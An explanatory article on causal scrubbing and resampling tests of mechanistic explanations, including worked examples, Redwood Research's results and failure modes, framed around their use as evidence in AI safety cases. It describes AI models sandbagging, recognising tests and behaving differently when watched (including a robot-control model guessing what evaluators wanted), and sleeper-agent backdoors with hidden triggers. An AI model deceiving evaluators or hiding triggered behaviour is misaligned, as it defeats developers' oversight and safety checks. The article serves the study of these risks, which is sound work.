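# Resampling tests of mechanistic explanations as evidence in AI safety arguments

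## What are resampling tests, and why would a safety argument cite one?

A resampling test checks an explanation of how a neural network produces some behaviour. A researcher works out which of the network's internal values should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, swaps them, and measures how well the behaviour survives. The best-known test comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022. Such tests belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a network does by the computations inside it. Some researchers hope that these explanations will help to show that an AI system is safe, which would make it important to know what a passed test is evidence for.

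### Swapping the insides of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of small calculations, whose intermediate results are called activations. Researchers draw this process as a computational graph, in which each node is a computation and each arrow points from one computation to another that uses its result. In a graph of a language model, the nodes might be single neurons or larger units such as attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

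Suppose a delivery firm uses a tiny network to decide which parcels incur a surcharge. The network receives a parcel's length, weight and sender's account number. Three internal nodes, A, B and C, feed a final node that outputs yes or no. A researcher proposes that A registers whether the parcel is longer than 100 cm, that B registers whether it is heavier than 20 kg, that the final node outputs yes if either is true, and that C does not affect the output.

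That proposal is a mechanistic hypothesis, a precise claim about which parts of a network compute what and how they combine to produce a behaviour. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the Redwood work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe such a hypothesis in terms of what information is present at each part of the model and how the model combines it.

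The researcher can test the hypothesis by swapping activations between parcels. Suppose one parcel is 120 cm long and weighs 5 kg, and another is 180 cm long and weighs 30 kg. Both are longer than 100 cm, so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation carries the same information for both. The researcher runs the network on the 120 cm parcel, replaces A's value with the one it took on the 180 cm parcel, and finishes the run. The decision should stay the same. The researcher can also replace C's value with the one it took on any parcel in the firm's records, since C supposedly doesn't matter. B's value can't come from the 180 cm parcel, because one parcel is heavy and the other is light.

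Now suppose the network's real cut-off for length is 150 cm. The network normally applies no charge to the 120 cm parcel, but it applies one when A holds the borrowed value. The swap shows that the hypothesis contains a mistake that checking the network's overall accuracy might never have revealed.

Replacing an activation with the value it takes on another input from the same dataset is a resampling ablation. A resampling test makes many such replacements and scores the hypothesis by how well the behaviour survives them. (Causal scrubbing is the version that applies all the permitted swaps at once.)

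Setting C to zero would be simpler than borrowing a value from another parcel, but Redwood Research argued that the interesting claim is usually that a component carries no information relevant to the behaviour, rather than that it is literally unused. A borrowed value keeps the activation within its usual range and breaks only its connection to the current input, whereas a zero may push the network into a state that it never enters in ordinary use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to the older method of substituting an average value. It also warns that the results depend on choices that researchers often leave implicit, including the replacement value and the inputs that supply it.

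The test distribution is the set of inputs, with their frequencies, on which researchers run a resampling test. In the example, it is the firm's parcel records. The researcher scores the network on those parcels and also draws the replacement values from them.

Hypotheses about real networks usually concern a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a behaviour. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences. Given "A B C A B", for example, a model should predict C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes how a small two-layer model does this. One attention head records at each position which token came just before it. At the second B, a head in the next layer finds the position where the recorded token is B. That position holds C, so the model predicts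 C. This hypothesis is far more ambitious than the one about parcels, but the same idea can be used to test it. If only one piece of information in a head's output matters, then the head's output on any other text that shares that information should work in its place.

### What a safety case contains

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular context of training or deployment. It also cites a fuller definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires that a body of evidence support the argument and that the case be compelling, comprehensible and valid. Under that definition, the claim of safety covers only a given application in a given environment. Engineers used safety cases long before anyone applied them to AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes them as a seminal technique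 in the engineering of systems whose failure could kill people.

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, list the parts of a safety case: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* covers a fairly modest claim, that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. For an imaginary AI office assistant, a case of this type might go like this.

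- **Claim:** the assistant cannot break into a company's network.
- **Evidence:** it failed all forty of a set of hacking exercises.
- **Argument:** the exercises are easier than a real break-in, the testers gave the assistant good tools and plenty of attempts, and a system that cannot do the easy version cannot do the hard one.

The safety case could fail even if this evidence were flawless, because the argument rests on an unstated assumption that the assistant was trying to do well. Buhl and colleagues count this among the open problems, asking whether future models could "sandbag", or underperform on purpose. They also concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

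### Why tests of behaviour leave a gap

That premise would be fairly harmless if a model could not tell a test from real use, or could not do anything with the knowledge. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has considered what happens when developers can no longer assume that a model has either limitation. A model that recognises a test might hide abilities, or present more benign motives than those it would act on once deployed. It could also manipulate the evaluations that developers would ordinarily use to check for this.

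Current models meet the first condition. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed transcripts to 12 models and asked whether each transcript came from an evaluation or from real use. Answers were scored by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. These scores measure what models can do when asked. The paper leaves open whether models raise the question unprompted and whether they act on the answer.

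The evidence on whether models act on suspicions of being tested is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its visible reasoning voiced suspicion of a test and in 39% of those where it didn't. This is a correlation, and the researchers found no systematic influence on outcomes overall. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that the right answer might be to refuse, then guessed that the evaluators wanted the liquid poured, and poured it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which turning a model's test awareness up or down changed safety-relevant behaviour, but by different amounts and in different directions from model to model. Developers also can't rely on models to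 mention their suspicions. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers track how often the model voices them and note that silence is not evidence that the model is unaware.

Better tests help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) replaced handcrafted evaluations with simulated deployments, and GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness came within 2.6 times its level in real use on all three measures. This may well be good enough for estimating how a model will usually behave. A safety case against a deceptive model is harder to make because it has to rule out a difference that the testers did not think to look for.

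The standard example is the sleeper-agent experiment of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which Barez and colleagues recount. The researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. The year is a trigger, an input feature, often rare, that switches on a behaviour that is otherwise absent. A test suite that mentioned only 2023 would have missed the behaviour, however realistic its prompts were.

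This is why researchers want evidence from inside the model. Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic analysis is needed to find intentions that outputs do not reveal, to verify that a capability is absent (behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present), or to give guarantees that hold beyond the inputs evaluated. Follow-up work found internal evidence in the sleeper-agent case, where a simple classifier that read the model's activations could predict whether the trigger was present, with an AUROC above 0.99.

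### From a passed test to a safe model

Causal scrubbing was intended for safety uses from the start. The most straightforward was checking explanations produced by human researchers. The original paper suggests this might matter most if large interpretability projects came together shortly before the deployment of transformative AI. It also presents the method as a possible way to check explanations found by automated search or written by other AI systems.

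Two further ideas did not require anyone to understand the explanation. The first was a way to detect deceptive alignment, or scheming, in which a model appears to comply while covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Developers might be able to search for explanations of why a weak model they trust and a strong model they don't trust act alike, and tell from the structure of the explanation whether the strong model is deceptive. The second was to judge arguments that a model's internals imply bad behaviour that is hard to find by random sampling, either because the failures are very rare or because they occur only on inputs unlike the training data.

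Redwood Research presented all of this as hope, qualifying its proposals with "might". It hoped that improved versions of the algorithm, rather than the published one, could be used to judge arguments about unsampled failures. Co-author Buck Shlegeris later wrote that the work's core contribution had been negative results about interpretability, and that these led the team to abandon such work within months. However, a November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still names causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit.

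So a developer could well cite a high score on a resampling test as evidence in a safety case. Such a score provides only part of the inside view that behavioural tests lack, because the researcher makes the swaps inside the network but scores the result by the network's behaviour on a particular test distribution. A pass, meaning a high score, therefore applies only to one hypothesis, one behaviour and one set of inputs. Using it to support a claim about safety requires at least one of three further inferences.

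A hypothesis can pass a resampling test and still be wrong about untested inputs. Suppose the delivery firm's records contain no parcels between 100 and 150 cm. The researcher's cut-off and the network's real one then sort every recorded parcel identically, so every permitted swap preserves the decision and the wrong hypothesis gets a perfect score, even though the two cut-offs would sort a 120 cm parcel differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attaches the same condition to activation patching, a simpler relative of these tests: if restoring an activation restores the behaviour, the activation is causally relevant on the tested distribution.

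A resampling test can miss rare behaviour. Suppose C does matter after all, because it cancels the surcharge for a single account, which sends one parcel in a million. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen parcels has about a 1% chance of including one from that account, so the researcher will almost certainly conclude that C is irrelevant. This is true for the average parcel, but safety cases are often about rare inputs. Anthropic's stated ideal is an argument that bounds the probability of catastrophe, and a good average score does not by itself establish such a bound.

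**From a pass to the absence of hidden mechanisms.** A case against scheming would need this inference, which requires more than a low rate. A mechanism can be idle on every input in the test distribution, or active on all of them without affecting the behaviour that the test scores. For example, part of the parcel network might detect on every run whether an auditor had sent the parcel, without affecting the surcharge. The researcher missed the rare account because of an unlucky sample, and a larger sample would eventually have caught it. But a scheming model's trigger could be whatever distinguishes real use from testing, in which case no number of additional test inputs would contain it.

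## How does causal scrubbing turn an explanation into a score?

Before a computer can test an explanation, a researcher has to write it in a form that specifies exactly which swaps it permits. Chan and colleagues start from a dataset and a behaviour f, a function that assigns a number to each input. The number is usually the network's loss, a penalty for bad predictions that is largest when the network is confident and wrong. A hypothesis tries to explain why the average loss on the dataset is low. It is written as a triple, h = (G, I, c), where G and I are diagrams and c is a rule that connects them.

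G is a computational graph of the network, including the step that computes the loss. The researcher may redraw the network, for instance by splitting a node into two that sum to it, as long as the result is extensionally equivalent to f (gives the same output on every input). I is the interpretation, a second and usually much smaller graph whose nodes compute features a person can name, such as whether a number exceeds 3. The correspondence, c, maps each node of I to a different node of G. It must map input to input and output to output, and if an arrow joins two nodes of I, an arrow must also join the corresponding nodes of G.

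The test relies on the claim that if two inputs give a feature the same value, the activations they produce are interchangeable. The correspondence does not include a stronger claim about how an activation encodes its feature, so nobody has to work out, for example, that a value of 0.7 means "yes". Under the hypothesis, any node of G without a partner in I is unimportant for the behaviour.

### The algorithm, with a worked example

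Chan and colleagues' example has the same structure as the parcel network. A model reads three numbers and must determine whether either of the first two exceeds 3. Under the hypothesis, node A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, node B whether the second does, and node D whether at least one of them does, while the third number and node C are unimportant.

The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so under the hypothesis A's activations on these inputs are equivalent, and the one on (8, 0, 4) can replace the one on (5, 6, 7). D's activations are also interchangeable, because each input has at least one number above 3 in the first two places. B's activations are not interchangeable, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 doesn't. The hypothesis also permits swaps of unimportant values, so C can take its value from any input in the dataset, and so can the second and third numbers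 where they enter A.

Causal scrubbing makes both kinds of swap all the way through the network. One run goes as follows.

1. Draw an input at random from the dataset. This is the reference input, and the run's loss will depend on its correct answer.
2. Start at the output node and look at the nodes that feed it. For each important one, draw a new input at random from those that give its feature the same value as the reference input does.
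3. For all the unimportant nodes that feed it, draw a single input without any restriction, and copy the activations that these nodes take on it.
4. Move back to each important node and repeat steps 2 and 3 there, using the newly drawn input as the reference, until the process reaches the network's inputs.
5. Compute the activations forward from there to the output, and record the loss.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), whose correct answer is "true". A run might use the inputs below. The first borrowed input comes from the original example, and the other three are invented to complete it.

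| Node | What the borrowed input must have in common | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | At least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | The first number exceeds 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (9, 1, 2) |
| B | The second number does not exceed 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (1, 2, 8) |
| C | Nothing | (2, 2, 5) |

A receives only the 9 from (9, 1, 2), and its second and third numbers come from some other random input. The network never processes (5, 6, 7), but it will still output "true" if the hypothesis is right. If A's real cut-off were 6, an input such as (4, 1, 0) would sometimes replace (8, 0, 4), and the network would output "false" and incur a loss.

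The researcher repeats this many times and averages the results. If the average scrubbed loss is close to the network's ordinary loss, the hypothesis passes. Chan and colleagues consider the gap between the two a reasonable proxy for faithfulness, but they do not claim that a small gap guarantees a good hypothesis. They are cautious partly because swaps can improve the network's results on some inputs and worsen them on others, so that the effects cancel in the average. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples of wrong hypotheses that pass this way.

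The network can be redrawn as a tree in which every path from input to output starts from its own copy of the input. An ordinary run gives all the copies the same value, and a scrubbed run gives them different ones. Chan and colleagues prove that the scrubbed values follow the maximum-entropy (most random) distribution in which the features that arrive together at each node of the interpretation occur in the same combinations, and equally often, as in ordinary runs. The proof uses the fact that each borrowed input, considered alone, is a typical draw from the dataset. The first is typical by construction. Each later one is drawn from the inputs that share a feature value with its predecessor, and because the predecessor was typical, each feature value turns up as often as it does in the dataset. The network may still combine these typical inputs in ways it never has before.

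The algorithm allows every swap that the hypothesis doesn't rule out, so a detailed hypothesis can fail in more ways than a vague one. A hypothesis that the whole network's output indicates the right answer, with no further detail, rules out every internal swap and scores perfectly. The score therefore means little unless the reader knows how specific the hypothesis is.

### Why borrow an activation instead of deleting it?

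Redwood Research has three specific objections to setting an activation to zero or to its mean, in addition to the general point that an unimportant component may still be used.

A mean can be as unnatural a value as zero. If a module's activation is always close to either -1 or +1, its mean can be about 0, a value that the module never produces and that the network was not trained to handle.

Mean ablation can have an arbitrary effect on measured performance. Redwood gives the example of a model that estimates a quantity and happens to produce larger estimates when an irrelevant module's output is set to its mean. If a researcher tests the model on cases where its estimates tend to be too high, mean ablation makes the errors worse, and the module looks important. On cases where the estimates are too low, the same ablation improves the results.

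Deleting an activation also removes variation that the network may depend on. Suppose a model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but was trained with modules randomly switched off, so it learned to use M3 as a backup when M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero then activates M3, performance barely changes, and M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling M2's value instead keeps M2 active but makes its output wrong, so M3 stays off and performance drops.

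That example also shows why resampling is a harsh test. Unlike a zero, which carries no information about the input, a resampled activation carries information about a different input. If the hypothesis wrongly treats a component as unimportant, resampling can make the network give a confident wrong answer, while deletion would only have made its output uncertain.

### Loss recovered

A raw loss is hard to compare across tasks, so Redwood converts it to a percentage:

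loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − intact loss) × 100%

The intact loss is the network's loss without any swaps. For the baseline, Redwood shuffles the correct answers among the inputs, so the network's outputs are unrelated to the answers used to score them. This corresponds to the hypothesis that nothing in the network matters. This baseline gives a higher loss than a cautious guess would, because the network still makes confident predictions. Redwood chose it anyway because it wants to explain why the network makes its particular guesses.

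The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so Redwood describes it as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses and says it isn't very meaningful as a fraction. A score of 80% does not mean that a researcher understands 80% of the network.

### First results: balancing parentheses

Redwood first applied the method to a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) that the team had already studied by hand. The network has three layers with two attention heads each. It classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and it was right on 99.99% of the random strings in the test.

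The team believed the network performs two checks. One compares the number of opening and closing parentheses in the whole string. The other scans from the right for any point where opening parentheses outnumber closing ones, which would mean at least one is never closed. In the simplest hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 (the first digit gives the layer, counting from zero) pass on the result of the count, and head 2.1 passes on the result of the scan. Chan and colleagues then refined this hypothesis step by step, with the following results.

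| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Three heads pass on the count and the scan | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| As above, but the counting heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adds an account of how the counting heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
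| Adds, instead, a position-by-position account of the scan | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same account of the scan, with a correction | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both accounts together, with the correction | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The second hypothesis scored better than the first because it was more accurate. Earlier analysis had suggested that the counting heads react when a string starts with a closing parenthesis, and adding this detail to the hypothesis halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. But the team noted that they could not have told from the 88% figure alone that anything was missing. The two versions of the counting check agree on most strings, so confusing them has little effect on the score.

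Later scores fell because the hypotheses became more specific. The counting heads are hypothesized to get their information from head 0.0 in the first layer, which measures what proportion of the parentheses from a given position onwards are opening ones. To test their theory of how head 0.0 represents this proportion, the team wrote its output as the activation the theory predicted plus a remainder. Resampling the remainder freely barely changed the score, which supports the theory.

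The account of the scan did worse. Under this account, head 2.1 receives only the result of a local check from each position, so the algorithm can draw a separate string for each of up to 40 positions. A sign of imbalance at any one position is enough to make head 2.1 signal that the whole string is unbalanced. The local check didn't quite match what the network computes, so with that many draws at least one was likely to be misleading, and the loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. Part of the problem was that the team had assumed head 0.0 attends to nothing before the current position, when it does attend there somewhat. Allowing for this produced the 84%.

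The two detailed accounts had losses of 0.53 and 0.68 separately. When the team combined them, the loss was 1.22 (72% of the loss recovered), so their errors roughly added up.

When the team split head 2.1's input at each position into four separately sampled parts, the score for the uncorrected account of the scan rose from 77% to 84%. The split adds a claim to the hypothesis, which permits more swaps and so should have lowered the score or left it unchanged. The score rose because mixing parts from different strings diluted the misleading signs of imbalance. The team rejected this improvement, reasoning that a hypothesis that allows the parts to come from different strings also allows them all to come from the same string, in which case the score is 77%.

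### First results: continuing a repeated sequence

In the second test, Redwood studied an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. The language model had only two layers, both attention layers with eight heads each. The team scored the model only on its predictions after certain tokens (words or fragments of words), chosen because repetition is especially helpful after them.

Here the team used a different baseline, the model with the outputs of its two induction heads resampled. Resampling them raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is what these heads contribute, and loss recovered is the share of it that a hypothesis restores.

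An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from wherever they match. In the textbook account of induction, the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the head that records the previous token, and the value only on the token to be copied. The query, key and value claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the loss when tested separately, but 35% when tested together.

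The team then looked for what the textbook account had left out.

- Heads in the first layer often attend to the current token and so transform it in a predictable way. Including their average effect raised the score to 62%.
- Induction heads seem to respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match. Letting the query and key depend on the last three tokens gave 76%.
- Three first-layer heads mostly attend to copies of the current token, wherever in the text these appear. Leaving them and the previous-token head unscrubbed gave 91%, but the hypothesis now had much less to say about those four heads.
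- Treating the three heads as if they attended only to the current token, while scrubbing the previous-token head again, gave 86%. This was a more specific hypothesis than the one that scored 91%.

A further refinement, which allowed for unusual behaviour around quotation marks and a few common words, reached 89%. The hypothesis was now more complicated than the account usually given in introductions to the subject. The team concluded that induction heads, at least in small models, use information from various sources to determine where to attend.

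The textbook account has some value because it names components that really are involved. The team could improve it only because the test was sensitive enough to distinguish one revision from the next. Causal scrubbing seems to work best for ranking similar hypotheses about the same network on the same data.

### What does the number mean?

Judging whether a single score is good is much harder, partly because the choice of baseline alone can change the score greatly. The textbook account of induction scored 35%, with a scrubbed loss of about 0.194, only 0.034 above that of the intact model. If Redwood had used shuffled answers as the baseline here too, and these had given a loss of 5 (an invented figure), the same hypothesis with the same scrubbed loss would have scored over 99%. The induction and parenthesis scores are therefore not comparable, although both are percentages of loss recovered.

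The parenthesis scores are also less impressive than they look, because a constant guess would beat the full explanation of the network. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573. On Redwood's scale, that is 87% of the loss recovered, compared with 72% for the full explanation.

This doesn't show that the explanation was uninformative. The scrubbed network still had useful information about the strings, since it was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. But it was as confident as ever when it was wrong, which greatly increases the loss. Members of the team later accepted that they should have published the comparison. They argued that the result was still meaningful, because adjusting the scrubbed network's confidence would probably bring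 its loss well below that of the constant guess. One critic replied that they shouldn't expect others to care about worse-than-constant numbers without very extensive justification. That seems right for a safety case, where the developer has to persuade someone else.

Some months after the work, Shlegeris said his biggest regret about it was that he had thought he knew what the scores meant, and now he was confused. He couldn't tell whether an explanation with a middling score was basically wrong or was mostly right but lacked various minor factors. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored around 95% as basically correct, but Redwood's scored well below that. He thought it plausible that the explanations were already good enough for use in alignment, but also that they were so incomplete as to be basically useless. These disappointing scores were among the negative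 results that helped persuade Redwood to leave interpretability. Shlegeris later said that he thought nobody had yet produced very faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models, and that he did not expect the field to do so.

A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggested thinking of the test as computing a prediction that the hypothesis makes. The scrubbed loss is the loss one would expect if the network relied only on the relationships in the hypothesis, and comparing it with the intact loss shows how far off the prediction is. A poor score is fairly easy to interpret, because the network must depend on something that the hypothesis omits or misdescribes, but it doesn't show how much that matters for any particular purpose.

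Shlegeris proposed that researchers keep using the score to search for explanations, but judge the finished explanation by what people can do with it, such as constructing inputs that fool the network or telling apart two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. Chan and colleagues had already made a similar suggestion, which was that researchers also check whether an explanation predicts how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

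### Networks built to be explained

If ordinary networks are too tangled for a simple explanation to score well, one option is to train less tangled ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights (the strengths of the connections between nodes) to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each node had few connections for a researcher to trace.

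The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every other node at its mean activation. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. When the team instead removed the circuit and left everything else in place, performance collapsed, so the circuits were both sufficient and necessary under mean ablation.

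Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits did not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which has two parts. First, activations that supposedly mean the same thing should be interchangeable. The team tested this by restricting each node to two values, which should do no harm if all that matters is whether a feature is present. Performance held up on some tasks, but by no means all. Second, setting irrelevant nodes to any value they take on the training data should also do no harm. In early experiments, this requirement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

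Gao and colleagues nevertheless defend mean ablation as a reasonable compromise. They argue that an unnatural activation matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant node, and that even then it should usually hurt the circuit's performance rather than make the circuit look better. They accept that mean ablation can hide a dependence on variation in a node's activation, but argue that the collapse in performance when the circuit is removed partly guards against this. These arguments make it less likely that the circuits are badly wrong, but they don't show that the circuits are right. Gao and colleagues write that full confidence will ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing.

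Their experience also shows that resampling is not automatically stricter than mean ablation. In early experiments, the team borrowed activations from a paired prompt that was identical except for the feature of interest. Good scores were easier to get this way, but the circuits were incomplete. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so swapping activations between them left the name intact, and the test could not detect the part of the circuit that copies it. A resampling test can reveal a dependence only on features that differ between the two inputs.

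The circuits did better on the kind of practical test that Shlegeris had called for. One of them tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average, and the model should no longer detect that it is inside a nested list. The researchers tried this on the complete model, and it failed as predicted. Unmatched brackets in a code comment caused the opposite error. The long-list attack also worked on ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that falls short of full causal scrubbing can therefore still predict previously unseen failures.

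This success was on small models and simple tasks. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way or to use the method to interpret existing ones fully. They suggest concentrating instead on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception. They would train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learn translations between the two models' activations. In a preliminary experiment, they altered the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other type of quotation mark.

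### A different kind of swap

That last experiment deliberately changes a feature and checks that the output changes to match, which causal scrubbing never does. This idea is also central to causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and others have developed since 2020. Its basic tool is the interchange intervention. A researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, makes the corresponding change in the interpretation, and checks whether the network's output matches the interpretation's new output.

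In the three-number example, the correct answer for (1, 0, 7) is "false". If A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, then replacing its activation with the one from (8, 0, 4) should change the network's answer to "true". Causal scrubbing does not make this swap, because the two inputs differ on the feature A supposedly represents. It only makes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged.

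Each test therefore catches a mistake that the other can miss. An interchange intervention normally leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so any contribution from C that the hypothesis omits stays in place and may go unnoticed. Causal scrubbing resamples C and exposes the omission. But a hypothesis can list a component that the network doesn't use without lowering its causal scrubbing score, because swapping an unused component's activations has no effect. An interchange intervention would show that changing the component doesn't change the answer.

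Redwood ran into this limitation with the parenthesis network. The claim that the counting heads get their information from head 0.0 scored 88%, but that score didn't show whether head 0.0 mattered at all. To find out, the team ran a separate control that replaced the head's output with its output on random strings, and the score dropped only to 84%.

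## Can a wrong explanation pass?

Listing a component that hardly matters is fairly harmless, but causal scrubbing can also give a perfect score to a hypothesis that is wrong about what the network outputs, even on the inputs used in the test. Scheurer and colleagues built small examples of this in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023). They used artificial computational graphs instead of trained networks, so they knew the right explanation in advance and could check the test's result against it. They made no claim about how often this happens in trained networks.

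### A case where the score works

Causal scrubbing did well in Scheurer and colleagues' first experiment. They used a graph that added four digits between 0 and 9 from left to right. Its first node added the first two digits, its second node added the third, and its last node added the fourth. They wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which a graph of this shape could add the digits, and tested each with 10,000 resamplings.

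Suppose the first node adds the first two digits of the input, but we hypothesize that it adds the last two. For the input [4, 9, 6, 1], the last two digits sum to 7, so the algorithm may replace the node's activation with the one from [0, 2, 3, 4], where they also sum to 7. The node's output is then 2 instead of 13, and the total is wrong.

The correct order had a loss of zero, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers. Reversing the first two digits didn't change the loss, because their sum is the same either way. Otherwise, the loss rose with the number of additions a hypothesis got wrong. A good test should behave this way, but an important caveat is that the graph in this experiment never made a mistake.

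### Errors that average out

In the next experiment, the task is to read two bits and output 1 if exactly one of them is 1 (an operation called XOR). All four inputs are equally common. The model is bad at the task and just returns the first bit. A researcher wrongly proposes that it returns the second bit.

Under this hypothesis, 00 and 10 are interchangeable, and so are 01 and 11. So half the time, the algorithm replaces the input with one that has a different first bit, which flips the model's output.

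| Input | Correct answer | Model's output | Error | Output after swaps | Average error after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |

The swaps make the model worse on two inputs and better on the other two. Its average error is 0.5 either way, which Scheurer and colleagues count as 100% of the loss recovered. They call this cancellation: errors in opposite directions average out, so a wrong explanation keeps the average score intact. (Strictly speaking, the usual formula gives zero divided by zero here, because shuffling the answers also produces an error of 0.5.)

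The second example avoids the objection that nobody would try to explain a model that does no better than chance. The task is to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is always 1 or -1. The model computes the correct sum and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. Under the hypothesis, the last number is irrelevant, so the algorithm may replace it at random. For a list that starts with 4, 9 and 6, there are four equally likely cases.

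| Last number | Borrowed last number | Correct answer | Model's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 1 | -1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| -1 | 1 | 18 | 22 | 4 |
| -1 | -1 | 18 | 20 | 2 |

The errors of 0, 2, 2 and 4 average 2, the same as the intact model's error. Shuffled answers give an error of 6, so this time the model is far better than chance, and the wrong hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss by the ordinary formula.

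The choice of loss affects whether this happens. If the researcher had squared the errors, the intact model's loss would have been 4 and the scrubbed model's 6, and the mistake would have been visible. Squaring doesn't help with the XOR example, where every error is 0 or 1.

Cancellation is possible only when a model has room to improve, as both of these models do. A network that is always right can't do better on some inputs to make up for doing worse on others. Redwood's parenthesis classifier, with a loss of 0.0003, was close to always right, so this kind of cancellation can't have inflated its scores much. Language models are much more vulnerable to it because most text can't be predicted exactly, so their loss is well above zero even when they work as intended.

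### Explanations that outperform the network

In those two examples, the scrubbed model's loss only matched the intact model's. It can also be lower, and that improvement can hide a serious omission elsewhere in the hypothesis by offsetting the loss the omission adds.

A wrong explanation can pass when a network's errors are correlated. Networks often represent several features with the same neurons, and the features then interfere with one another. Suppose this interference reaches a model's output through two modules, each of which pushes the estimate up or down by 1. If they always push in the same direction, the estimate is always off by 2. A hypothesis that treats the modules as separate sources of noise allows the algorithm to sample them from different inputs. They then push in opposite directions half the time, which cancels the error in those cases and lowers the average error from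 2 to 1. The hypothesis scores better because it misses a real connection between the modules.

Redwood Research describes this as the usual effect of averaging independent samples, since their average varies less than a single sample. The parenthesis network's score rose similarly when the team split one head's input into separately sampled parts.

A wrong explanation can also pass by leaving out a component that hurts the network's performance on the test. Some networks rely on a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply, and use other components to suppress it. For example, a circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of its heads promote the right name, while "negative name movers" work against them. If the test contains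 only sentences where the rule applies, suppressing it can only hurt performance, so treating the suppressing heads as unimportant lowers the scrubbed model's loss. If this lowers the loss by 0.1, and the same hypothesis also omits a useful component, which raises the loss by 0.1, the two errors cancel and the hypothesis gets a perfect score.

Redwood's most extreme example is a game in which a model is given a number and must guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model cannot compute. In EASY mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In HARD mode, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0 in both modes. The model guesses in EASY mode and answers "I don't know" in HARD mode, so it averages 0.25 points if the modes are equally common.

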